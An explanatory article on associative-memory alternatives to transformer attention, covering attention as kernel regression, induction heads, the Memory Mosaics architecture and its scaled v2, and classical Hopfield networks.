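# Associative-memory alternatives to transformer attention and their interpretability

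## Attention as a memory of keys and values

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one word of a text to another. Attention works much like a memory. It keeps a labelled record for each earlier word and blends the records whose labels best match the current word. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried replacing it with simpler memories. The question is whether memories whose contents people can understand could replace attention without making the models less capable.

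### The attention layer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, it draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and predicts again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

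*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the paper's base model, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector it received.

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query $q$ with every stored key $k_i$, and uses the results to average the values $v_i$:

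$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}\;v_i$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, the dimension of the key vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. In language models, a mask limits the sum to the current token and earlier ones, so the model cannot use the token it is predicting.

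The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Its weights are the same for every input, so it can store general knowledge from training, while attention handles information specific to the current text.

The attention sum does not depend on the order of the stored pairs, so without position information a layer would receive the same pairs from "dog bites man" as from "man bites dog". To distinguish such sentences, Vaswani and colleagues added a position encoding to each token's vector. This encoding is a vector of sines and cosines that depends only on the token's position.

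### Retrieval as an estimate

Transformer designers have to repair this indifference to order. For a memory it is a natural property, and it leads to a useful reading of what attention computes. An associative memory, as Zhang, Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Mosaics*, define it, is a device that stores key-value pairs and returns a value when given a key. Retrieval is then a function of the query and the stored pairs:

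$$f\big(q;\{(k_1,v_1),\dots,(k_n,v_n)\}\big)$$

The curly brackets denote a set, so the order of the pairs does not matter. The pairs can therefore be treated as a statistical sample of $n$ observations of two related quantities, $K$ and $V$. Retrieving a value for $q$ becomes the ordinary problem of predicting $V$ from $K$, and a natural prediction is the conditional expectation $E(V\mid K=q)$, the average of $V$ when $K=q$.

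If a memory stores each token that follows an A in the sequence A B A B A C under the key A, a query for A returns a blend of two-thirds B and one-third C. The memory doesn't record which pair came last, so it cannot give C more weight for being the latest. Retrieving the latest value requires keys that include some information about time.

Exact repeats are the easy case. For a query that matches no stored key exactly, the memory needs a rule for how much each near miss should count. Nadaraya and Watson each published one in 1964, and statisticians call the method kernel regression:

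$$f(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\|q-k_i\|^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\|q-k_j\|^2}}\;v_i$$

Each stored value is weighted by how close its key is to the query, and the weight falls off with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) derives the same weighted average by finding the single vector $m$ that minimizes the squared errors $\|v_i-m\|^2$, with each error weighted by the closeness of its key to $q$. This amounts to fitting a constant near the query. The paper also derives the version of attention that results from fitting a sloping line there instead, but computing it is impractical for all but the smallest problems.

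Getting from here to attention takes one line of algebra. Expand the squared distance:

$$\|q-k_i\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|k_i\|^2-2\,q\cdot k_i$$

The weight on pair $i$ is therefore proportional to $e^{-\beta\|q\|^2/2}\,e^{-\beta\|k_i\|^2/2}\,e^{\beta q\cdot k_i}$. The first factor is the same for every pair, so it cancels between numerator and denominator. If all keys have the same length, the second factor cancels too, and what remains is

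$$f(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_j}}\;v_i$$

With $\beta=1/\sqrt{d}$ this is the attention formula. (Zhang and colleagues write the Gaussian without the half and let $\beta$ absorb the factor of 2 on the way.)

The original transformer does not enforce the condition that all keys have the same length. When the lengths differ, attention equals kernel regression with an extra factor of $e^{\beta\|k_i\|^2/2}$ on each pair, so a long key gets extra weight even if it lies far from the query. Some developers of large models already rescale queries and keys to a fixed length to make training more stable. Wang and colleagues point out that this also turns attention into a proper kernel regression.

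The equivalence also covers only the averaging. The keys and values in a textbook regression are measured data, but a transformer computes them with trained matrices. Most of the difficulty in understanding attention lies in what those matrices have learned.

### Bandwidth

The parameter $\beta$ sets how close a key must be to count as a match. Suppose a memory pairs the key $(1,0)$ with the value 10 and the key $(0,1)$ with the value 0. The query $(0.8,\,0.6)$ is somewhat nearer the first key. Its dot products with the two keys are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first pair gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-0.2\beta})$.

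| β | Weight on the value 10 | Weight on the value 0 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 9.8 |

At $\beta=0$ the query has no influence and the memory returns the plain average of the values. At $\beta=5$ it returns a blend of the two values, weighted towards that of the nearer key, and at $\beta=20$ it returns almost exactly the nearer key's value. The width of the Gaussian, which statisticians call the bandwidth, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, so it shrinks as $\beta$ grows.

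The best bandwidth depends on the data. A wide bandwidth biases the answer by mixing in values that belong to other keys, while a narrow one bases the answer on very few pairs, so any noise in their values carries over. A memory that stores more pairs has enough close neighbours to use a narrower bandwidth. *Memory Mosaics at scale* (Zhang and Bottou, 2025) uses this textbook result to argue that $\beta$ should rise as a memory fills.

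The example also shows a second reason to raise $\beta$. If the memory holds 999 pairs with the value 0, each scoring 0.6 against the query, and the same single pair with the value 10, the output at $\beta=20$ drops from 9.8 to about 0.5, because hundreds of tiny weights add up. Restoring 9.8 takes a $\beta$ of about 55. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, gives the general bound. If the best score beats all others by at least $\gamma$, the softmax weights differ from a perfect selection by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. The gap in scores needed to pick one item out of $n$ therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

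A standard transformer has no separate bandwidth setting. Its $\beta$ is fixed at $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/8 for the 64-dimensional keys of the original model. Training can still sharpen a head by increasing the norms of its queries and keys, which affects the scores the same way as raising $\beta$. But the sharpness is then encoded in the weight matrices, and an observer cannot read it as a single number.

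### In-context learning and the induction head

The contents of this memory come from the current text, so it can support in-context learning, which is learning without any change to the trained weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will often supply the French. Researchers measure in-context learning either by few-shot performance, which is how well a model does a task after seeing a handful of examples, or by how much the loss falls from early tokens to late ones. The two measures do not always agree. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the second measure in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

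The induction head is the best-understood mechanism behind it. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work: "Hakuna Matata, it means no worries for the rest of your days. Hakuna …". A model that has never encountered the phrase before can complete it by looking up what followed the first "Hakuna". The rule works for any A and B, so the model has learned a procedure rather than a table of word pairs.

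Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the gap between the loss on early and late tokens in the context grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. This is strong causal evidence for those small models, but the researchers acknowledged that they had only correlations for large ones.

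More recent work attributes less of in-context learning to induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. In the three models studied in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. However, the damage from removing induction heads grew with distance into the text, and in two of the models it eventually exceeded the damage from removing function-vector heads. Which heads matter more seems to depend partly on how in-context learning is defined. A replacement for attention must at least be able to perform induction, but this does not guarantee that it can do the other kinds of in-context learning.

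### Why attention needs two layers for it

A single attention layer cannot predict "Matata" after the second "Hakuna" by copying it from earlier in the text. The query at the second "Hakuna" comes from that token and its position. It matches the key of the first "Hakuna" well, but the value there also comes from "Hakuna", so copying it would give "Hakuna Hakuna". The layer needs the value at the next token, "Matata". That token's key comes from "Matata" and its position and contains no information about the word before it, so the query does not match it. Position encoding does not solve the problem, because the distance back to the first occurrence varies from text to text.

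Two layers solve the problem as follows.

1. A head in the first layer matches on position. At each place $t$ its query fits the key at place $t-1$, and it copies the identity of that previous token into the vector at $t$. The copy goes through a matrix that changes its form, so that "preceded by Hakuna" stays distinct from "Hakuna". The vector at "Matata" now contains both "Matata" and "preceded by Hakuna".
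2. A head in the second layer builds its keys from the "preceded by" part. At the second "Hakuna" the query is "Hakuna", and it matches the key at "Matata". The value there is "Matata" itself, which the head copies to the output, raising the probability of that word.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, wrote this down as explicit weight matrices. Let $p_t$ be the vector for position $t$, $w(a)$ the vector for token $a$, and $r(a)$ the altered copy that stands for "preceded by $a$". The two layers then compute their matching scores with

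$$W_1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^{\top},\qquad W_2=\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^{\top}$$

If the vectors are nearly orthogonal, as random high-dimensional vectors are, then $p_t^{\top}W_1\,p_s$ is close to 1 when $s=t-1$ and close to 0 otherwise. Each matrix is therefore itself an associative memory, with contents that stay fixed after training.

Bietti and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task that isolates the skill. They generated text one character at a time from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that within each sequence, each trigger character was always followed by the same randomly chosen character. A model can learn which character follows a trigger only from the context. Two-layer models predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and about 95% when they varied. One-layer models reached around 55%.

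*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the input to solve the task, so better training alone cannot fix a model that is too small. In the proof, the input alternates marks and bits and ends in a question mark. One earlier mark is also a question mark, and the correct output is the bit right after it. The proof divides the input between Alice, who knows the bits, and Bob, who knows where the earlier question mark is. In a one-layer transformer, the key and value at each bit depend only on that bit and its position, and again carry no information about the neighbouring mark. Alice can therefore add up her share of every attention sum without knowing where the question mark is. She sends Bob the totals, and he adds his own share, completes the computation and reads off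 the bit. Because the question mark could have been anywhere, Alice's message must contain enough information to recover all the bits. The length of her message depends only on the number of heads, the vector dimension and the bits of numerical precision, so the product of these three must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

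The result bounds only the product of the number of heads, the vector size and the precision, so it does not rule out a single layer with few heads and enormous vectors or extreme precision. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type never show that a given number of heads must fail regardless of vector size and precision. The conclusion still holds for networks of practical size.

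An experiment by Olsson and colleagues shows why a standard transformer needs a second layer for induction. They altered the transformer so that each key became an adjustable mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key. With these "smeared" keys, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had never done before, and deeper models developed it earlier. Induction requires a stored pair that links a token to its neighbour. The standard transformer uses one layer to make that link, but a different memory could store it from the start. Memory Mosaics, the architecture of Zhang and colleagues, does this and so needs only one layer.

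### Combining familiar parts

Associative memories are also claimed to support compositional generalization and disentanglement, which go beyond repeating a sequence seen earlier. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as when someone who knows red squares and blue circles recognizes a red circle at first sight. A network's internal representation is disentangled when separate components hold the factors that vary independently, here colour and shape. Disentanglement helps compositional generalization because a memory that stores colour and shape separately needs only one example of each colour and each shape, rather than the example of every combination that storing whole objects would require.

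### Older memories

All of this has a long ancestry. In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described a memory made of a grid of on-off switches, and in 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and others published versions with continuous numbers. The continuous memory stores all its pairs in a single matrix and reads them out by multiplication:

$$M=\sum_i v_i\,k_i^{\top},\qquad Mq=\sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i$$

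Retrieval is exact if the keys are orthogonal and have length one. If the keys are not orthogonal, the readout mixes in other stored values. The readout resembles attention without the exponential and the normalization, and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ above are memories of this type. The matrix stays the same size however many pairs it stores, a property that modern fixed-size memories have revived.

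John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns without separate keys. A damaged pattern serves as the query, and the network restores it step by step while lowering a quantity Hopfield called energy.

Memory networks, which Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes introduced in 2014, returned to storing each item in its own slot. A year later, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the hard choice of a slot with a softmax-weighted average over all slots, so that the whole system could be trained end to end by gradient descent. Their network still made its lookups one after another in a recurrent loop, which Vaswani and colleagues removed while keeping the softmax.

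## Memory Mosaics: memories that predict what comes next

Memory Mosaics grew out of the study of induction heads. Léon Bottou, of Meta and New York University, helped Bietti and colleagues analyze how a transformer builds an induction head from two layers, and then helped design an architecture that needs only one. In this architecture, Zhang and colleagues keep the kernel regression that attention resembles but change what each stored key-value pair contains. The key describes what has just happened and the value describes what happened next, so looking up the present situation returns a prediction.

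### One memory unit

The building block is the memory unit, an associative memory with two trained functions that compute its keys and values. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the vectors that enter the unit, one per token. Then

$$k_T=\varphi(x_T,\,x_{T-1},\dots),\qquad v_T=\psi(x_{T+1},\,x_T,\dots)$$

The key depends only on the present and the past, but the value also depends on the next input, which has not arrived yet at time $T$. The unit deals with this by storing each pair one step late:

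1. When $x_T$ arrives, the unit has everything it needs to compute the previous value $v_{T-1}$, and it stores the pair $(k_{T-1}, v_{T-1})$.
2. It computes $k_T$ and uses it as the query. The memory now holds $T-1$ complete pairs and returns an estimate of the unknown $v_T$.
3. When $x_{T+1}$ arrives, the true $v_T$ becomes known, and the cycle repeats.

With kernel regression as the retrieval rule and keys of equal length, the output at time $T$ is

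$$y_T=\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{e^{\,\beta\,k_T\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}e^{\,\beta\,k_T\cdot k_j}}\;v_i$$

This is close to the attention formula, but $k_T$ takes the place of the query and the sum stops at $T-1$, whereas a transformer's mask lets it run up to $T$.

Leaving out that term matters in training, when the computer processes a whole text at once and the future tokens are already there. The value $v_T$ contains $x_{T+1}$, the token the model has to predict, and its key $k_T$ is identical to the query. If the sum included position $T$, that value would get the highest possible score, and the model could reach a low loss by copying the answer. It would then be useless for generating text, where the next token doesn't exist yet.

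With the stricter mask, $y_T$ contains no information from after time $T$, because the query $k_T$ and the latest value in the sum, $v_{T-1}$, both depend only on inputs up to $x_T$. The same holds for a stack of layers, because the second layer's inputs at time $T$ then also depend only on tokens up to $T$, and that layer uses the same mask. If values reached three steps ahead, the mask would have to exclude the three latest positions.

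### Induction in a single layer

Take the sequence A B C A, and let each key represent the current token and each value the next one. If the keys of different tokens are orthogonal, the unit goes through these steps:

| Time | Token | Pair stored at this step | Complete contents | Output for the current token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | none | empty | none |
| 2 | B | A→B | A→B | B |
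| 3 | C | B→C | A→B, B→C | half B, half C |
| 4 | A | C→A | A→B, B→C, C→A | almost entirely B |

At time 4, the query A matches the first stored key exactly and the other two not at all. With $\beta=5$, the first pair gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+2)$, or about 0.99, so the memory returns B, following the induction rule with only one layer.

At times 2 and 3, the memory has no useful information about what follows B and C, because neither has occurred before. The unit still returns a blend of stored values because its weights always sum to one, and at time 2 it returns its only stored value with full weight. The rest of the network has to learn when to discount these outputs.

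A transformer uses its first layer to attach "preceded by A" to B. A memory unit makes that link when it stores the pair. The smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues tried achieve the same result by adding the previous token to the key, whereas Memory Mosaics add the next token to the value.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this saving when they trained networks of different depths on simple children's stories. Very shallow Memory Mosaics reached a slightly lower loss than transformers with the same number of blocks, and the advantage disappeared as both grew deeper. They explain that a Memory Mosaic with $n$ blocks performs more like a transformer with $n+1$ blocks, and that the extra block makes a large difference at $n=1$ but a negligible one at $n=12$. The results fit this explanation, but a loss curve can't show which mechanism produced them.

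### How the unit computes its keys and values

Keys that represent only the current token can support nothing beyond the simplest induction. For language, Zhang and colleagues build each key from a leaky average, a running sum in which older inputs gradually fade:

$$\bar k_T=W_\varphi x_T+\lambda\,\bar k_{T-1},\qquad k_T=\frac{\bar k_T}{\|\bar k_T\|}$$

The matrix $W_\varphi$ and the number $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, are learned during training. An input from $s$ steps ago has weight $\lambda^s$ in the sum.

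In the sequence "sour apple juice sweet apple pie sour apple", the last "apple" is the query position. If $\lambda=0$, both earlier occurrences of "apple" match the query equally well, and the memory returns an even blend of "juice" and "pie". If $\lambda=0.5$, the query and the first "apple" key both also contain some of the "sour" just before them. If $W_\varphi$ turns the words into orthogonal vectors of length one, the query has a dot product of 0.98 with the first "apple" key and 0.84 with the second. At $\beta=20$, this small difference gives "juice" a weight of 0.93 and "pie" 0.06. One layer can thus match short phrases as well as single words.

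Each memory unit has its own $\lambda$. In a trained network with one block and twelve units, the values ranged from 0.112 to 0.986. At the lowest value, the previous token has about a ninth of the current token's weight, and the token before that has about one per cent. At the highest, a token keeps half its weight after 49 steps, so the key summarizes something closer to a paragraph than a phrase.

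The value mixes two neighbouring inputs. Zhang and Bottou, who reuse this part of the design unchanged in the larger version, write it as

$$\bar v_T=\gamma\,W_\psi x_T+(1-\gamma)\,W_\psi x_{T+1},\qquad v_T=\alpha_\psi\,\frac{\bar v_T}{\|\bar v_T\|}$$

Training sets the mixing weight $\gamma$ and the overall scale $\alpha_\psi$. With $\gamma=0$ the value contains only the next input, as in the A B C A example. With $\gamma=0.3$ the memory would return a vector that combines A and B, which still contains the information needed to predict B.

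Dividing each key by its length makes retrieval a proper kernel regression, so an observer can read its bandwidth from a single number, $\beta$. Dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, so one stored pair can outweigh another by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta}$.

### Why queries and positions drop out

A transformer's induction head compares "the current token is A" with "the token before this one was A", and needs different matrices to produce the two. In a memory unit, the query describes the recent past as of now, and each stored key describes the recent past as of some earlier moment, so the same function can compute both. Two moments with the same recent history then get identical keys, which produce the highest score. Using one function also makes the comparison symmetric, so moment 10 resembles moment 50 as much as moment 50 resembles moment 10.

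Position encoding becomes unnecessary for a related reason. The first layer of the transformer's induction head uses it to find the previous token, but a memory unit already pairs neighbouring tokens. The unit also keeps some information about order, because its value contains the next input and its leaky average gives recent tokens more weight than old ones. It cannot select a token by position, such as the one exactly five steps back, because an average with a single fading rate cannot isolate one step.

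Despite this limitation, Zhang and colleagues found that their network and a transformer had very similar loss curves on the children's stories. They suggest that transformers mostly use position encoding to build that first induction head. But their evidence comes from short texts in very simple language. Tasks that depend on exact positions, such as reading a particular column of a table, would be a harder test.

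### Learning by training and learning by storing

The network learns in two ways. While reading a text, it adds key-value pairs to its memories without changing any weights. During training, gradient descent adjusts the functions that compute keys and values and the layers that combine the units' outputs. Zhang and colleagues call this training meta-learning because it improves how well the network learns while reading.

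The training loss averages over every position in a text, including the early ones, where the memories are nearly empty. A network that predicts well after ten stored pairs therefore has a lower loss than one that needs a hundred. Training can reduce the number of pairs a memory needs by changing its keys. If the speaker's mood makes no difference to what comes next, a key function that ignores mood will match situations that differ only in mood, so each stored pair is useful more often.

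It can also change the values, and therefore what each unit predicts. A hard target might split into several easier ones that separate units can learn from fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues call this predictive disentanglement. The word "mosaic" refers to how the network stores small fragments and recombines them.

### Persistent memory

The memories described so far are contextual, meaning they start empty with each new text. Knowledge that holds for all texts, such as the rules of grammar, goes into persistent memory units, which replace the transformer's feed-forward layers. Zhang and colleagues take this idea from Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2019).

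A persistent memory unit computes its query with the same kind of leaky average and retrieves with the same formula. But it holds a fixed number $N$ of pairs, which gradient descent sets during training and which then stay the same. Because the unit never stores new pairs, it needs no function to compute values.

The replacement is less drastic than it sounds, as the two formulas show:

$$y_{\text{persistent}}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\,\beta\,q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{\,\beta\,q\cdot k_l}}\;v_j,\qquad y_{\text{feed-forward}}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma(q\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

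In an ordinary feed-forward layer with $N$ hidden units, the rows of the first weight matrix act as keys and the columns of the second act as values. The activation function $\sigma$ applies to each hidden unit separately. The persistent memory uses a softmax instead, so the weights of its hidden units have a fixed sum, and increasing one reduces the others. A feed-forward layer receives only the vector at the current position, while the leaky average gives a persistent memory some of the preceding vectors too.

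Zhang and colleagues still interpret the output of a persistent memory as a prediction of some quantity. But nobody has written that quantity as a function, so a researcher would have to work out what it is after training.

Alternating the two kinds of memory lets the network compute more complicated keys and values than a single matrix could. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also lets the network direct information from one unit to another. Routes through persistent memories are fixed after training, even if the input determines which one is used. A contextual memory on the route could create new connections from the text, for instance after the first few sentences have shown what kind of document it is. Their argument is about what the design permits, and they do not trace any such route in the language experiments.

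### The full block beside GPT-2 small

To compare the two architectures, Zhang and colleagues built a Memory Mosaic modeled as closely as possible on GPT-2 small, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019. Both models split text into the same tokens and represent each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The Memory Mosaic has twelve memory units per layer, matching GPT-2 small's twelve attention heads. Each of its blocks contains a layer of contextual memory units followed by a layer of persistent ones.

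They chose the number of persistent pairs so that the blocks of both networks have nearly the same number of weights. Removing the queries saves one matrix per block, and the persistent memories need two that a feed-forward layer lacks, one to compute the keys and one to mix the outputs. With $d=768$, and leaving out small terms such as biases, the count per block comes to:

| Part of the block | GPT-2 small | Memory Mosaic |
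| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | $d^2$ | 0 |
| Keys | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Values | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Mixing the heads or contextual units | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Keys for persistent memory | 0 | $d^2$ |
| Feed-forward weights or persistent pairs | $8d^2$ | about $7d^2$ |
| Mixing the persistent units | 0 | $d^2$ |
| Total | $12d^2$ | about $12d^2$ |

The total is about 7.1 million weights. GPT-2 small has $4d=3{,}072$ hidden units in each feed-forward layer, while the remaining budget leaves the Memory Mosaic room for the equivalent of about 2,700 persistent pairs. Outside the blocks, the Memory Mosaic also needs no weights for position encoding. Any difference in performance is therefore unlikely to come from size.

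### Why the design should be transparent

Zhang and colleagues say they understand Memory Mosaics far better than transformers, for two reasons. The first is predictive disentanglement, which would explain why training divides the work among the units as it does. The second is that each contextual unit has an explicit target. Its output $y_T$ estimates $v_T$, which the function $\psi$ defines exactly, so an observer can wait one step, compute $v_T$ and measure the estimate's error.

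A transformer's head can't be checked this way, because it returns an average of vectors computed from earlier tokens, and nothing that arrives later shows what the output should have been. Researchers have to work out the head's purpose from its effects on the rest of the network. The later paper adds that associative memory is itself a simple concept, and Zhang and Bottou connect this simplicity to the explicit bandwidth, the symmetric comparison and the absence of position encoding.

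An explicit target can still be hard to understand. In the first block, $x_{T+1}$ represents the next token, so $W_\psi$ picks out certain properties of that token, and a researcher could list which tokens give similar values. In the tenth block, $x_{T+1}$ is the output of the previous nine blocks. The target is still a known function of that vector, but its meaning depends on what the vector means. Researchers face the same difficulty with transformers.

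The training loss depends only on the network's final prediction of the next token, not on how accurately each unit predicts its target, $v_T$. A unit's estimate comes from the retrieval formula and can be poor if the keys contain little information about the values. A unit might help the network in a way that has little to do with predicting $v_T$ accurately, in which case its target would be a misleading guide to its function.

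### Memory Mosaics v2

Zhang and Bottou made three changes to the design before scaling it up. They trained two models, one with about 1.5 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the other with about 10 billion parameters and 32 layers.

The first change concerns the bandwidth. The original network uses the same $\beta$ whether a memory holds ten pairs or ten thousand. In v2, $\beta$ grows with the number of pairs $n$:

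$$\beta=\beta_1\,n^{\alpha}+\beta_0$$

Training adjusts all three parameters, starting from $\beta_0=\beta_1=e^{1.5}\approx4.48$ and $\alpha=1/3$. With these initial values, the memory becomes steadily more selective:

| Pairs stored | β | Angle from the query at which a key gets half the weight of a perfect match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 22 | 14° |
| 1,000 | 49 | 10° |
| 8,000 | 94 | 7° |

The formula follows a textbook estimate in which the best width, $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, shrinks as $n^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions of the data, so $\beta$ should grow as $n^{2/(p+4)}$. An exponent of 1/3 is correct for $p=2$, but the models' keys have far more dimensions. Dividing the vector size by the number of heads gives 128 for both models, for which the textbook exponent is about 0.015 and $\beta$ would hardly change. Trained keys may vary along only a few of those dimensions,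 which would justify a larger exponent. A memory with many pairs also needs a higher $\beta$ to keep thousands of poor matches from outweighing a good one. The textbook rule therefore motivates the form of the equation, but the best exponent has to be learned in training.

The second change lets the content of the text control how keys fade. Under the original rule every token pushes its predecessors back by the same factor $\lambda$. Zhang and Bottou give the example of "tom-and-jerry" and "tom- - -and- - -jerry", which mean the same but receive different keys. If each word and each hyphen is one token and $\lambda=0.5$, "tom" enters the key at "jerry" with weight 0.06 in the first version and 0.004 in the second. The new rule is

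$$\bar k_T=g_T\,W_\varphi x_T+\lambda_T\,\bar k_{T-1},\qquad g_T=e^{\,W_g x_T},\qquad \lambda_T=e^{-|W_\lambda x_T|}$$

The gate $g_T$ sets how strongly the current token enters the key, and $\lambda_T$ sets how much of the earlier content remains. Both are single numbers that depend on the token's vector. For a hyphen, training could make $g_T$ about 0.02 and $\lambda_T$ about 1, so extra hyphens would leave the key almost unchanged. For a token that marks a new topic, a $\lambda_T$ near 0 would erase what came before.

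The idea comes from recurrent networks, which compress all their past input into a fixed-size state. In Memory Mosaics, the recurrence only computes keys, and the memory still stores every key-value pair.

The third change splits each contextual memory in two. Zhang and Bottou plotted the weight the original network gives to earlier tokens and found that it depends strongly on distance for the most recent tokens and hardly at all for the rest. They concluded that a single memory was handling both kinds of dependence. In v2, a short-term memory at position $t$ holds the pairs from $t-h+1$ to $t-1$, and a long-term memory holds those from 1 to $t-m$. Each has its own key function, value function and bandwidth, and a final matrix combines their outputs.

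The window $h$ is always 256, so the short-term memory holds at most 255 pairs. The delay $m$ is a random number between 64 and 256 in training, and 64 in use. With a delay of 64, the two memories share the 192 pairs from $t-255$ to $t-64$, which softens the boundary between them. Because the boundary moves during training, the long-term memory cannot learn to rely on a pair being at a particular distance. Information that depends on position therefore goes into the short-term memory, and the long-term memory keeps what holds at any distance. The random delay appears to help with long texts. In the smaller model, trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, it raised question-answering accuracy at about 32,000 tokens from 15.9% to 31.7%.

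The split makes the network larger. Two memories need six matrices per block (keys, values and output mixing for each), while a transformer's attention layer needs four. The extra matrices account for nearly all of the difference between the large model's 9.9 billion parameters and the 8.8 billion in the transformer Zhang and Bottou compare it with.

They also dropped the original form of persistent memory. For the sake of speed, v2 has the feed-forward layer that many current transformers use, known as SwiGLU:

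$$W_2\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)*W_3x\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The star means that the two vectors are multiplied element by element. Zhang and Bottou still call this layer persistent memory because they consider a two-layer network interchangeable with a memory of key-value pairs. The two may be interchangeable for storing knowledge, but the activations of a SwiGLU layer can be negative and do not sum to one, so its output is no longer a weighted average of stored values and can no longer be read as a prediction. These layers hold about 5.6 billion of the large model's 9.9 billion parameters, so the argument for transparency covers less than half of the weights in v2.

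### The cost of keeping every pair

Neither version takes less computation than attention. A contextual memory keeps every pair and compares each new query with all of them, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Zhang and Bottou trained their models on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, then fine-tuned them on texts of up to 32,768. A text eight times as long takes about 64 times as many comparisons in each long-term memory. The short-term memories need fewer comparisons because their window has a fixed size.

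Zhang and colleagues point out that the definition of an associative memory does not require this exhaustive search. They chose it partly because its gradients are easy to compute. One alternative is locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts keys into buckets so that similar keys usually end up together, and compares a query only with the keys in its own bucket. Another is to limit the size of the memory and discard the least recently used pair. Zhang and Bottou leave the computational demands of very long texts to future work, and suggest approximate hashing and hierarchical memories.

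## Hopfield networks: memories that retrieve by lowering an energy

A memory unit retrieves in one pass, but a Hopfield network repeatedly updates the query until it stops changing. Each update lowers the network's energy, a number that depends only on the network's current state and stored patterns.

The case for building on such networks is that researchers can write down the energy function. The network settles only at low points of this function, so researchers can work out in advance what the memory can return, prove that retrieval ends, and find which damaged inputs lead to which stored pattern. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, also hope for practical benefits. A language model could stop computing early on easy inputs, once its energy stops falling, and designers could add a term that raises the energy of unwanted outputs.

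### The classical network and its limit

Hopfield's 1982 network has $n$ units, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. To store the patterns $x^1,\dots,x^m$, it connects every pair of units with a weight that counts how often the patterns give them the same sign, minus how often they differ:

$$W_{ij}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{m}x_i^\mu x_j^\mu\quad(i\neq j),\qquad E(s)=-\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}W_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

The energy $E$ has the form of the Ising model, which physicists first used to explain magnetism (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026, *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*). A positive weight lowers the energy when its two units agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ.

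Retrieval starts from a damaged pattern and updates one unit at a time, setting each to the sign of its total input $h_i=\sum_j W_{ij}s_j$. If this changes the unit from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, the energy changes by $-(s_i'-s_i)h_i$. This is negative because $s_i'$ has the same sign as $h_i$, so every change lowers the energy. Since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

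The argument requires symmetric weights, $W_{ij}=W_{ji}$. If unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, the two keep flipping forever, and no energy function can describe them. Every later version of the design also needs this symmetry.

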